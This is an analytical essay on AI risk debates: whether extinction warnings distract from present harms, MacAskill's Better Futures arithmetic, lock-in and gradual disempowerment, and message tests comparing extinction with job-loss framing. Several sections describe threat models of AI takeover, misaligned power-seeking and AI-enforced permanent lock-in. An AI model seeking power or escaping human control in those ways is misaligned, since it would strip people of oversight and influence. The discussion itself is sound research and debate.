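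Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, so they could be right about public concern while Richards and colleagues are right about agendas. One weakness of the comparison with COVID-19 is that a virus and the climate are separate subjects competing for news coverage, whereas extinction and bias are both reasons to regulate AI. A legislator alarmed by either may call a hearing that covers both, and governments can increase the time they give to AI.

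Political attention to AI grew in 2023, at least in Washington. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the most extreme dangers. Members of Congress proposed bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. But proposing a bill is easy, while votes and debating time are scarce. The balance was different at the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential danger.

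The executive order helped change the mind of one prominent critic, Arvind Narayanan, who had reviewed the British government's discussion paper. Responding to the Zurich article, he said he had believed for more than a year that he had been wrong about distraction. He considered individual opinion and the coalitions that influence policy separately, and thought the feared distraction had happened in neither case. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

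Legislators can also neglect the deeper causes of present harms for reasons unrelated to extinction. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of committee reports from American state legislatures, finds that the committees discussed algorithmic bias but reduced it to a matter of requiring companies to assess their models' risks. They treated AI as unavoidable and saw their job as limiting its dangers, so they rarely asked how to define bias or whether a system's benefits justified using it at all. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in Britain warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of human extinction distract them from nearer problems, including cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee added that catastrophic risks were less likely but could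 not be excluded.

None of this measures how officials spend their time. A good test would count the hours that parliaments and regulators gave to each kind of harm before and after a prominent warning, and compare countries where the warning received more coverage with those where it received less. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the claim that extinction warnings take regulators' time away from present harms is still the least tested part of the dispute.

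Richards and colleagues also argue that some rules meant to prevent extinction could make present harms worse, which would be a problem even if governments had unlimited time. Restrictions on publishing AI models and their training data might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to check models for bias, and might protect the largest companies from competition. Requiring every researcher to fill out a questionnaire on how their work affects existential risk could take effort away from checking whether the work is reproducible. These problems are real, and a survey of public concern would not detect them. But they are objections to particular rules, and other rules, such as independent testing and a duty to report accidents, would help with both kinds of danger.

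Even with perfect records of attention and spending, people would still disagree about what counts as a distraction. Moving some officials from credit scoring to loss of control is sensible if AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but a waste if the chance is negligible. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, and much less in their values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

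## Better Futures and the longtermists who no longer centre extinction

People who agree that human extinction would be unacceptable can still disagree about whether preventing it should come before everything else. William MacAskill, co-author of the best-known case for strong longtermism, raised this question in August 2025 in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a series from Forethought, the research group where he works. He argues that humanity could avoid every catastrophe this century and still end up with a future only a fraction as good as it could have been. A longtermist would then have about as much reason to improve the futures in which we survive as to make survival more likely.

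### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill describes the expected value of the long-term future as S × F. S, or "Surviving", is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. F, or "Flourishing", is how good we should expect the future to be if it does, as a share of the best feasible future.

In his main example, which is close to his own views, S is 80% and F is 10%. The expected value is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible future. He then works out how much we would gain by completely solving each problem:

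- If survival became certain, the expected value would rise from 0.08 to 0.10. The risk of not surviving therefore costs 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.
- If every future in which we survive became as good as possible, the expected value would rise from 0.08 to 0.80. Failing to flourish therefore costs 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

On these numbers, the value lost by failing to flourish is 36 times the value lost by failing to survive. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

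The general formula for the ratio is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S). It comes to more than one whenever S is larger than F, so the argument only needs humanity to be closer to the maximum on survival than on flourishing. The size of the ratio varies enormously:

| Chance of surviving (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Cost of not flourishing, as a multiple of the cost of not surviving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
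| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.1 |

The first four rows use figures from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell. The last two apply the formula to people who expect a catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, but that the world would do fairly well if humanity survived, should treat survival as nine times as large a problem as flourishing. MacAskill accepts in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that his argument fails for people who think the danger is very high.

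The ratio compares solving the same fraction of each problem. If we compare gains of one percentage point instead, flourishing matters only 8 times as much, because a point of F adds 0.008 and a point of S adds 0.001. The small expected loss from not surviving also depends on the future being mediocre, so improving the future makes survival more important. If humanity were already on course for the best feasible future, the same 20% risk would reduce expected value by 0.2, ten times as much.

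### What the numbers leave out

The 20% risk in the example includes both extinction and futures in which a worthless AI civilisation permanently disempowers people without killing them. For extinction alone, MacAskill cites estimates of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of highly accurate forecasters. Putting the 4% into the formula and leaving F at 10% raises the ratio to 216.

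The figure for F depends on a very high standard, because MacAskill and Trammell define the best feasible future as the outcome at the 99.99th percentile of what a person thinks could happen. Even a world that most people would call a utopia might score badly. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill imagines a large and happy population that has ended war, restored the natural world and stays in the solar system until the sun dies. If value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, this society achieves about one part in 10²² of what is possible, since our descendants could reach roughly 10²² stars.

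MacAskill himself finds that hard to believe. Philosophers usually measure value with gambles, so an F of 10% means that the future we should expect is worth no more than a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. He told the symposium that it seems wrong to give up a guaranteed utopia for a 10% chance of one twenty times larger and a 90% chance of extinction. He added that the rival views also have serious problems and that he has no theory he is happy with. The choice of theory matters because if an ordinary utopia deserves a score of 90%, and humanity is likely to reach one if it survives, then a 20% risk of catastrophe loses more than twice as much expected value as failing to flourish.

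MacAskill also sets aside the ordinary reasons for preventing a catastrophe, such as not wanting oneself and one's family to die, though he doesn't deny their importance. The ratio of 36 therefore doesn't measure what a government owes its citizens, and an official who used it to justify cutting pandemic defences would be misusing it.

One of MacAskill and Trammell's arguments further lowers the value of preventing catastrophes. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average F is 10% and the risk is 20%, as in the main example. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that they live in the badly run world is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02), or 95%. The future they have saved then has an expected value of only 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% they would have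 assumed. The argument assumes that badly run worlds are also more dangerous. But AI might be dangerous mainly because it is technically hard to control, in which case a well-run world could also be in danger.

How much good it does to work on a problem also depends on how neglected and how tractable the problem is. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. The last two roughly cancel out, so taken literally, these guesses would make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. They conclude only that the two are "in the same ballpark", which suggests they don't much trust the exact figures. They also say that if their case fails, it is probably because nobody can do much about flourishing yet.

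### Changes that might last forever

Bostrom's rule for doing the most good impartially is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, gives an example in which the rule goes wrong. In it, terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with engineered viruses this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also make the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts, because it would be more authoritarian and allow less moral diversity. Bostrom's rule recommends the government, even though the expected value of the future would be 95% of its potential with the government and 99% without it. Judged by expected value, the government would be worth having only if the risk were above 5%.

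Bostrom's rule would work if almost every possible future were either excellent or nearly worthless. He has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually improve until they were close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because a dictator who lived forever might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. Different groups might also divide up space, with some parts doing well and others badly. Their doubts seem right, since history offers little support for the idea that societies become good once they pass some threshold.

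The rule's defenders could also say that all effects except extinction fade with time, so nobody can make the distant future 5% better or worse. MacAskill and Assadi reply that civilisation could become locked in to a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because unlike human officials they can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check that their goals have not changed. Or different groups could settle different star systems and hold them permanently, if the distances make defence much easier than attack. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen told the symposium that his gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he hadn't thought about it much. There is little evidence for either estimate, because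 no institution has lasted even 10,000 years and the technology that might preserve one does not exist.

### The outcomes that now stand beside extinction

If lock-in is possible, a small group that seized power with the help of AI might keep it permanently, which could ruin the future without anyone dying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains that even totalitarian states have so far needed people to staff their armies, police and offices, and those people can refuse orders or let the government fall. If AI systems took over this work, rulers would no longer need these people's consent, and better surveillance could stop a revolt before it began. Permanent power could also come in stages. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who secures ten years in power, uses them to gain another twenty, and by then has AI capable of preserving the regime indefinitely.

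Gradual disempowerment, the main subject of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, could happen without a dictator or a plot. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because neither can run without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, firms that insisted on human control would lose to firms that did not, and workers would lose their wages and the power to strike. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. Redistributing the profits would replace the lost income, but it would also make people dependent on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

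Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading one that had no human followers left. People might stay comfortable while losing their influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford to live, so gradual disempowerment could also end in extinction. That step is harder to believe than the loss of influence, because a very rich economy could feed everyone with a tiny share of its output. Krueger, who initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, co-wrote the paper, so interest in these slower dangers is not limited to people who dislike extinction warnings.

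*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) begins with the present harms that critics of the extinction frame already worry about. In a scenario set in 2040, years of AI-generated propaganda, insecure household devices and mass surveillance have worn down trust in institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The earlier harms have left society too weak to recover from a blackout it might otherwise have survived.

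If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing ordinary harms also protects humanity's future, and there is much less reason to argue over which danger distracts from the other. Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the most advanced AI and a network of regulators who watch particular sectors and share warnings. One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. But this explains why a collapse would spread, not why it would be permanent, and the world economy recovered from the pandemic.

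*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a scenario that includes blackouts across three continents, since data centres need electricity.

Vast suffering is the most extreme of these alternatives because it could be worse than having no future at all. Digital minds could exist in enormous numbers and might be able to suffer, and MacAskill and Trammell note that people might deny them any right to welfare out of self-interest. Fin Moorhouse, another author of the series, explains in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the essays leave out such futures to keep the argument focused, not because he or MacAskill think them unimportant. Including them would change the simple formula's implications,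 because MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. If F were negative, a higher chance of survival would make the expected future worse.

MacAskill and Assadi use a future of this kind against the view that value has an upper limit. Most people feel that a utopia ten times larger would not be ten times better, but that a hell ten times larger would be about ten times worse. If goodness has a limit that a single happy solar system nearly reaches, and badness has none, then even a tiny chance of suffering across many star systems outweighs everything good about the future. The view would then imply that extinction is better than survival, which MacAskill and Assadi treat as a reason to doubt it.

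### Why longtermists changed their emphasis

In May 2026 Michelle Hutchinson, who identifies as a longtermist, published *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum. She wrote that a decade earlier, people who cared about the very distant future mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone. Many now focus on dangers they don't expect to cause extinction, especially an extreme concentration of power.

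MacAskill replied with a little evidence for this impression. He had surveyed people at a summit on existential security that February, and they ranked the concentration of human power through AI first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they were probably not typical. Another commenter, Tobias Häberli, remembered the history differently. He thought effective altruists had been unusually focused on extinction two or three years earlier, and had talked more about hopeful visions of the future a decade earlier.

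Hutchinson gives three reasons why the change might be justified:

- Language models have turned out to understand human requests fairly well, which makes an AI with completely alien goals seem less likely.
- AI has advanced quickly but without a sudden leap. Ambitious people may therefore have time to plan how to control superintelligence, while governments may not have time to stop them.
- The American government has opposed laws on AI safety and shown less respect for the separation of powers than longtermists had expected.

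The reason about language models is the weakest, because a system can understand what people want without caring about it. The other two are better reasons to fear that people will misuse AI, but they don't make AI itself any safer.

Hutchinson also suspects that some of the change has social causes. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made the ambitions of AI executives much more vivid, and politics in the United States became more tribal. More people outside the movement also began working on AI risk. Many of them find dictatorship more plausible than extinction, which gives longtermists an incentive to emphasise it. Jordan Arel suggested in the comments that people working on extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists once the label became a liability. In that case, some of the apparent change would only be in who uses the word. Hutchinson decided to give dangers other than extinction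 somewhat more priority, but worried that this was partly deference to the general mood.

MacAskill's own explanation is more radical. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, he wrote that AI safety "isn't about preventing 'extinction' in the relevant sense", because an AI that took power would still build a civilisation and spread to the stars. The forum had used a similar definition for its *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025, when participants debated whether preventing extinction was a better use of further effort than improving the futures in which we survive. For the debate, "extinction" meant the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI. MacAskill thinks there is a less than 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 that stops such life from ever reaching the stars.

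He also thinks people would survive an AI takeover, with a probability of perhaps 80%. He estimates that all of present civilisation could run on about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so if even a few AI systems had a slight wish to keep humans around, they could do it with a tiny share of what was available. This is a reasonable argument that AI would not need to kill everyone for resources, but AI might still kill people because they were a threat, or as a side effect of something else. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, is much more pessimistic. He told the symposium that without an enforced global moratorium there is about a 90% chance that misaligned superintelligence will wipe out the biosphere this century.

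The specialist definition would also badly mislead the public. Someone who heard that AI was very unlikely to cause extinction would not expect that this could still be true if every human died.

### Whether extinction should still come first

Mogensen wrote in the symposium that "extinction is forever", whereas the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions are far more likely to fade. Hutchinson shares this intuition, and *An epistemic critique of longtermism* makes the same case, giving better vaccine production as an example of something that clearly reduces extinction risk. But as Thorstad showed in *High risk, low reward*, if the risk stays high, preventing extinction once mostly postpones it.

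Many longtermists expect the risk of extinction to fall once people have settled other planets and no single disaster can reach everyone. Ben Millwood pointed out under Hutchinson's post that the distances between settlements could also protect ideas and social structures, so they might make a bad form of government permanent too. This is the best reply to Mogensen, but it doesn't make the two cases equal, because extinction is permanent whatever happens to technology, and the claim that a dictatorship could last forever depends on a forecast about machines that don't yet exist.

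Extinction is also much easier to define than a flourishing future. Even people who disagree about what makes life good can agree on whether anyone is alive. MacAskill is wary of fixed visions of an ideal society because some utopian movements of the twentieth century did extraordinary harm. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions carefully, so that society can find its own way to a good future. This avoids committing to one ideal society, but it gives little help in deciding between two treaties or two grants. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* wanted practical guidelines for finding better options than reducing existential risk, not just an argument that such options exist. MacAskill admits in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that the case "stands or falls" with the concrete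 actions on offer, which he describes only briefly. The objection is weaker against warnings about particular disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is almost as easy to recognise as extinction.

A more basic argument is that nothing else can go well unless humanity survives. This is true, and in MacAskill's own formula the value of the future is zero if S is zero. But it doesn't follow that more effort should always go to survival. A hospital cannot work without electricity, yet once the supply is fairly reliable, extra money may do more good if spent on nurses. The worst futures also require survival. In the forum's *Discussion Thread* (2025) for the debate week, one user judged the value of a future where civilisation survives to be positive, but "not robustly so". The argument is strongest if people can correct their mistakes later, because survival then preserves the chance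 to improve everything else.

In the symposium, a forum user called OscarD argued that because almost everyone agrees extinction would be terrible, a broader coalition would support preventing it than improving the distant future, which makes success more likely. MacAskill accepted this but replied that if so many people want to survive, others will eventually pay for their protection, so longtermists can do more good on problems nobody else will fund. Valuing lives much as Shulman and Thornley do, he estimated that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk that they all die. Two participants doubted that the official value of a life, which is meant for comparing small safety measures, is a good guide to what a country would pay to avoid extinction. Governments have so far spent far less than MacAskill's estimate, so the demand he expects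 may take a long time to appear.

Agreement matters for legitimacy as well as tactics. Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser, gave the symposium a deliberately cynical description of attempts to steer the distant future: "longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values". Preventing extinction leaves later generations free to choose their own values, while trying to shape those values may take away some of that freedom. This is a serious objection to letting a small group decide how humanity should divide up the stars, but it has much less force against efforts to prevent a dictatorship, because those efforts would keep power more widely shared. Hutchinson notes that concern about extreme concentrations of power unites many people who find extinction implausible. Broad agreement is therefore a good reason to put preventing extinction ahead of the more exotic plans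 for the far future, but not clearly ahead of preventing permanent tyranny.

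## A message test that ranked extinction last, and a book that led with it

Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, but warning people about it may not move them to act. In late 2025, two groups of campaigners who feared AI and wanted governments to restrain it gave opposite advice on what to tell the public. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book with extinction in its title. In November, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should start with jobs and children, because extinction came last when they tested messages on Americans.

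Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more of the public to demand action on AI. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so they are not sceptical about extinction risk. They want a popular movement because politicians tend to follow lobbyists and donors on subjects that voters rarely think about. They think three years of warnings about extinction have failed to produce that movement.

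### Eighteen messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans took part in an online test of 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message came up about three times per person, or some 3,500 times in all. A score of zero means that people picked a message as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

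| Theme | Average result | Differences between groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | Best | Strongest among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also strong, and the most consistent from message to message | Stronger among women and people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Stronger among Trump voters and the oldest |
| Inequality | Weak | Stronger among people aged 25 to 34 |
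| Mental health | Weak | Stronger among people aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Last | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

Trippenbach and colleagues state in their abstract that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, *From catastrophic to concrete*, repeats this. But in the paper's detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and did somewhat better among the youngest adults.

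The ranking is relative, so it can't show that extinction messages fail to persuade people. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people want to sign a petition. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. In the mental health theme, one line about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that the theme's average would have been about zero without it. A badly chosen line could have lowered the existential risk theme's average in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

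The message about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about inequality and mental health, even though nobody has yet used AI to kill thousands of people with a virus. Present harms therefore didn't always test better than future catastrophes.

The test's biggest limitation is that people only judged messages and didn't have to sign or write anything. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the danger as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

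### The people Trippenbach and colleagues would talk to first

The advice also draws on a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But when asked about particular effects of AI, 60% were concerned about its effect on human relationships and 57% about jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

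The survey also presented fifteen pairs of opposed statements and asked people to place themselves on a scale between the two. A statistical procedure then sorted respondents with similar answers into twenty groups. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these groups as the easiest to mobilise:

- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, about 20.2 million people across the five countries, are highly educated, protest more than average and use AI a lot. Most have mid-level office jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
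- **World Guardians**, about 31.2 million people, are richer, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions, worry about the climate, and are less afraid for their own jobs. Some 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

World Guardians are also almost twice as likely as other people to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. They are the closest group in the survey to a longtermist audience, though most are probably thinking of their grandchildren rather than people in the distant future. They may also be more open to warnings about extinction than the general public. Trippenbach and colleagues break down the message test by traits such as age, sex and vote, but not by these groups, so we don't know whether World Guardians would prefer to hear about jobs.

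### Death, doubling and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. They concede that they inferred all three from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence about AI.

The first is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by holding more tightly to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a slogan like "everyone dies" will catch people's attention but that most will then dismiss it.

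The evidence for the theory is weaker than they suggest. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had been thinking about their own deaths more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Many Labs 4 (2022) repeated this experiment with 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories and failed to find the effect, even where the laboratories followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory have objected to how some laboratories ran the study, so the failed replication does not refute the whole theory, but the theory is a poor basis for a campaign strategy.

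Even if the effect is real, becoming more attached to one's country is different from ignoring a warning. Research on frightening messages is more relevant. In a 2015 review of more than a hundred papers, mostly on health, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages usually change attitudes and behaviour, especially when they also tell people what they can do.

Trippenbach and colleagues' best example also involves death. They report that Google searches for AI regulation stayed near zero through the open letters and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 with news of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. If reminders of death made people turn away, they should have turned away from this story too.

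The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If something starts at one and doubles every month, there are two after the first month. Someone who expects one more each month will predict 13 after a year, but the true number is 4,096. Psychologists have found this mistake many times, including in educated people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, experiments found that correcting it increased support for social distancing, so campaigners may be able to correct it too. The bias could explain why people find it hard to believe that superintelligence might arrive within a few years. It less convincingly explains why they dislike a one-line message about extinction, which may not mention growth.

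The third reason draws on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. In a typical experiment, people recall a word such as "shy" more easily if the researcher has asked whether it describes them. The effect on memory is well established, but it doesn't show that people who remember a message will join a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues use the idea more broadly, to mean that every parent can imagine losing a child, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

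They discuss an obvious counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected American public opinion. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is their most plausible explanation, and it suggests that extinction warnings could work better after a real incident, even a much smaller one.

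### Why Yudkowsky and Soares lead with extinction

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. In their book, they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die. Because engineers cannot choose exactly which goals a system acquires in training, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system much more capable than people to pursue goals incompatible with our survival.

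A year before the book came out, MIRI (2024) announced in its communications strategy that it now put policy and communication ahead of technical research on making AI safe. It aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it thought nothing less would prevent disaster. MIRI noted that policymakers mostly work by compromise. Someone who wants better-tested AI can accept half of what they asked for, but in MIRI's view, everyone would still die if a treaty only delayed superintelligence by a few months.

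Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, written to accompany the book, gives four reasons for saying this openly:

1. People are good at noticing when someone is hiding their real concern. Arguments about a problem that the speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong, and listeners conclude that the speaker is confused or dishonest.
2. Hiding it is probably unnecessary. Soares describes dinners at which people worried about AI brought up terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years.
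3. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism will not stop companies from building superintelligence.
4. There may be no time to begin with familiar problems and work up to extinction over many years.

None of these reasons depends on future generations, and neither does the title. Its "everyone" means everyone now alive, and Soares thinks they could die soon. Scott Alexander had recommended much the same message in 2022. Future people would still matter to MIRI, which has long described its mission as making the long-term future go well. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a reader who doesn't care about the distant future has as much reason to oppose superintelligence as a longtermist does.

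The arguments for leading with extinction are weaker evidence about the public. Soares's dinners were with politicians and officials, who may know much more about AI than most voters, and he admits that he and Yudkowsky have no special expertise in politics. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he adds that softened warnings are useless at best, because they draw attention away from the real problem, and harmful at worst, because they seem "fishy". Soares thinks they have probably done harm already, but the failure of a campaign about bioterrorism could have many other causes, including industry opposition.

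### How readers received the book

The book became a bestseller, and MIRI (2025) announced in October that The New Yorker had added it to a list of the year's best books so far. Its endorsements were more unusual, with praise from several former national security officials and from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who called it a "clearly written and compelling account". Soares asked people in Washington which endorsements would impress officials there, and they told him the book's list of endorsers was changing their sense of what was acceptable to say.

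Publishers print only favourable comments, so the list of endorsements can't show what the average official thought. But one endorsement shows that a reader can reject the book's main claim and still support some of its policy. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the American military's AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but that the book's proposals for worldwide safeguards deserved serious consideration.

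Reviewers who already knew the subject were divided. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should give it a grant when other groups had more impressive staff and more famous supporters. MIRI answered that it had "moral clarity". Alexander contrasts this with most people in AI safety, himself included, who are uncertain and confused. Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, quoted by a commenter under *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), found the book more up to date and accessible than the authors' earlier writing, but less coherent.

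Clarity helps a campaign, but it is easier for people who are nearly certain, and most experts are not. Two months after the book appeared, MIRI's researchers made a more cautious case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and ask how governments should respond even if it is "only" that. They also list the drawbacks of the treaty they propose. It would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think that risk is greater if the race continues. This argument will convince many more people than the book's title, because it doesn't require them to agree that disaster is nearly certain.

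### The October statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, about five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people with little else in common, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

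The demand is close to MIRI's, but the presentation is closer to Trippenbach's. A short preamble lists the reasons for concern, starting with people becoming economically obsolete, then losing freedom, dignity and control, and ending with national security and human extinction. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign out of fear of mass unemployment or of a few companies deciding everyone's future. The requirement of public support also meets Olle Häggström's objection that nobody has asked the world's population to consent.

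There is no good evidence that the book led to the statement. The Future of Life Institute had been calling for a halt since 2023 and would have had its own reasons to try again. But the statement weakens the idea that campaigners must choose between a modest request and a warning of extinction. Its demand is drastic and targets superintelligence, and people can sign it for different reasons. By contrast, the one-sentence statement of 2023 mentioned only extinction and proposed no policy.

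### Tests that agree, and tests that do not

The strongest support for Trippenbach's ranking comes from a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, run in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong, reports the results on an index where the top theme, environmental harm, scored 100. Jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

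Jobs clearly won the American test, but in the other test they scored little more than half as high as environmental harm, a theme Trippenbach and colleagues had not tested. The difference may come from the countries, the five months between the tests or the choice of messages. It is a reason not to treat either ranking as a fact about human nature, though both put extinction last.

The British trial came closer to measuring action than the American test did, because participants could sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening or that threatened others, especially people they felt responsible for. Social Change Lab had said in its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that it wanted to produce evidence AI safety campaigners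 could use, so it had no obvious motive to make extinction warnings look bad.

The LessWrong essay also compares a protest of about 300 people in London in February 2026, the largest that the campaign group PauseAI had held, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is poor evidence, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching through London, and the residents had a nearby building to stop. The march also wasn't purely about extinction. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI organised it with a new group, Pull the Plug, and that marchers talked about water use, stolen artwork and corporate power. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people, which suggests, if anything, that a wider set of complaints brought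 out a larger crowd.

The essay also claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but that drop may not be real. It attributes the figures to the Seismic Foundation, yet Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, write that various polls show this concern holding steady at around 60%. Different questions could produce such different numbers.

Other experiments have found that people respond quite strongly to warnings of catastrophe. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more in favour of federal regulation.

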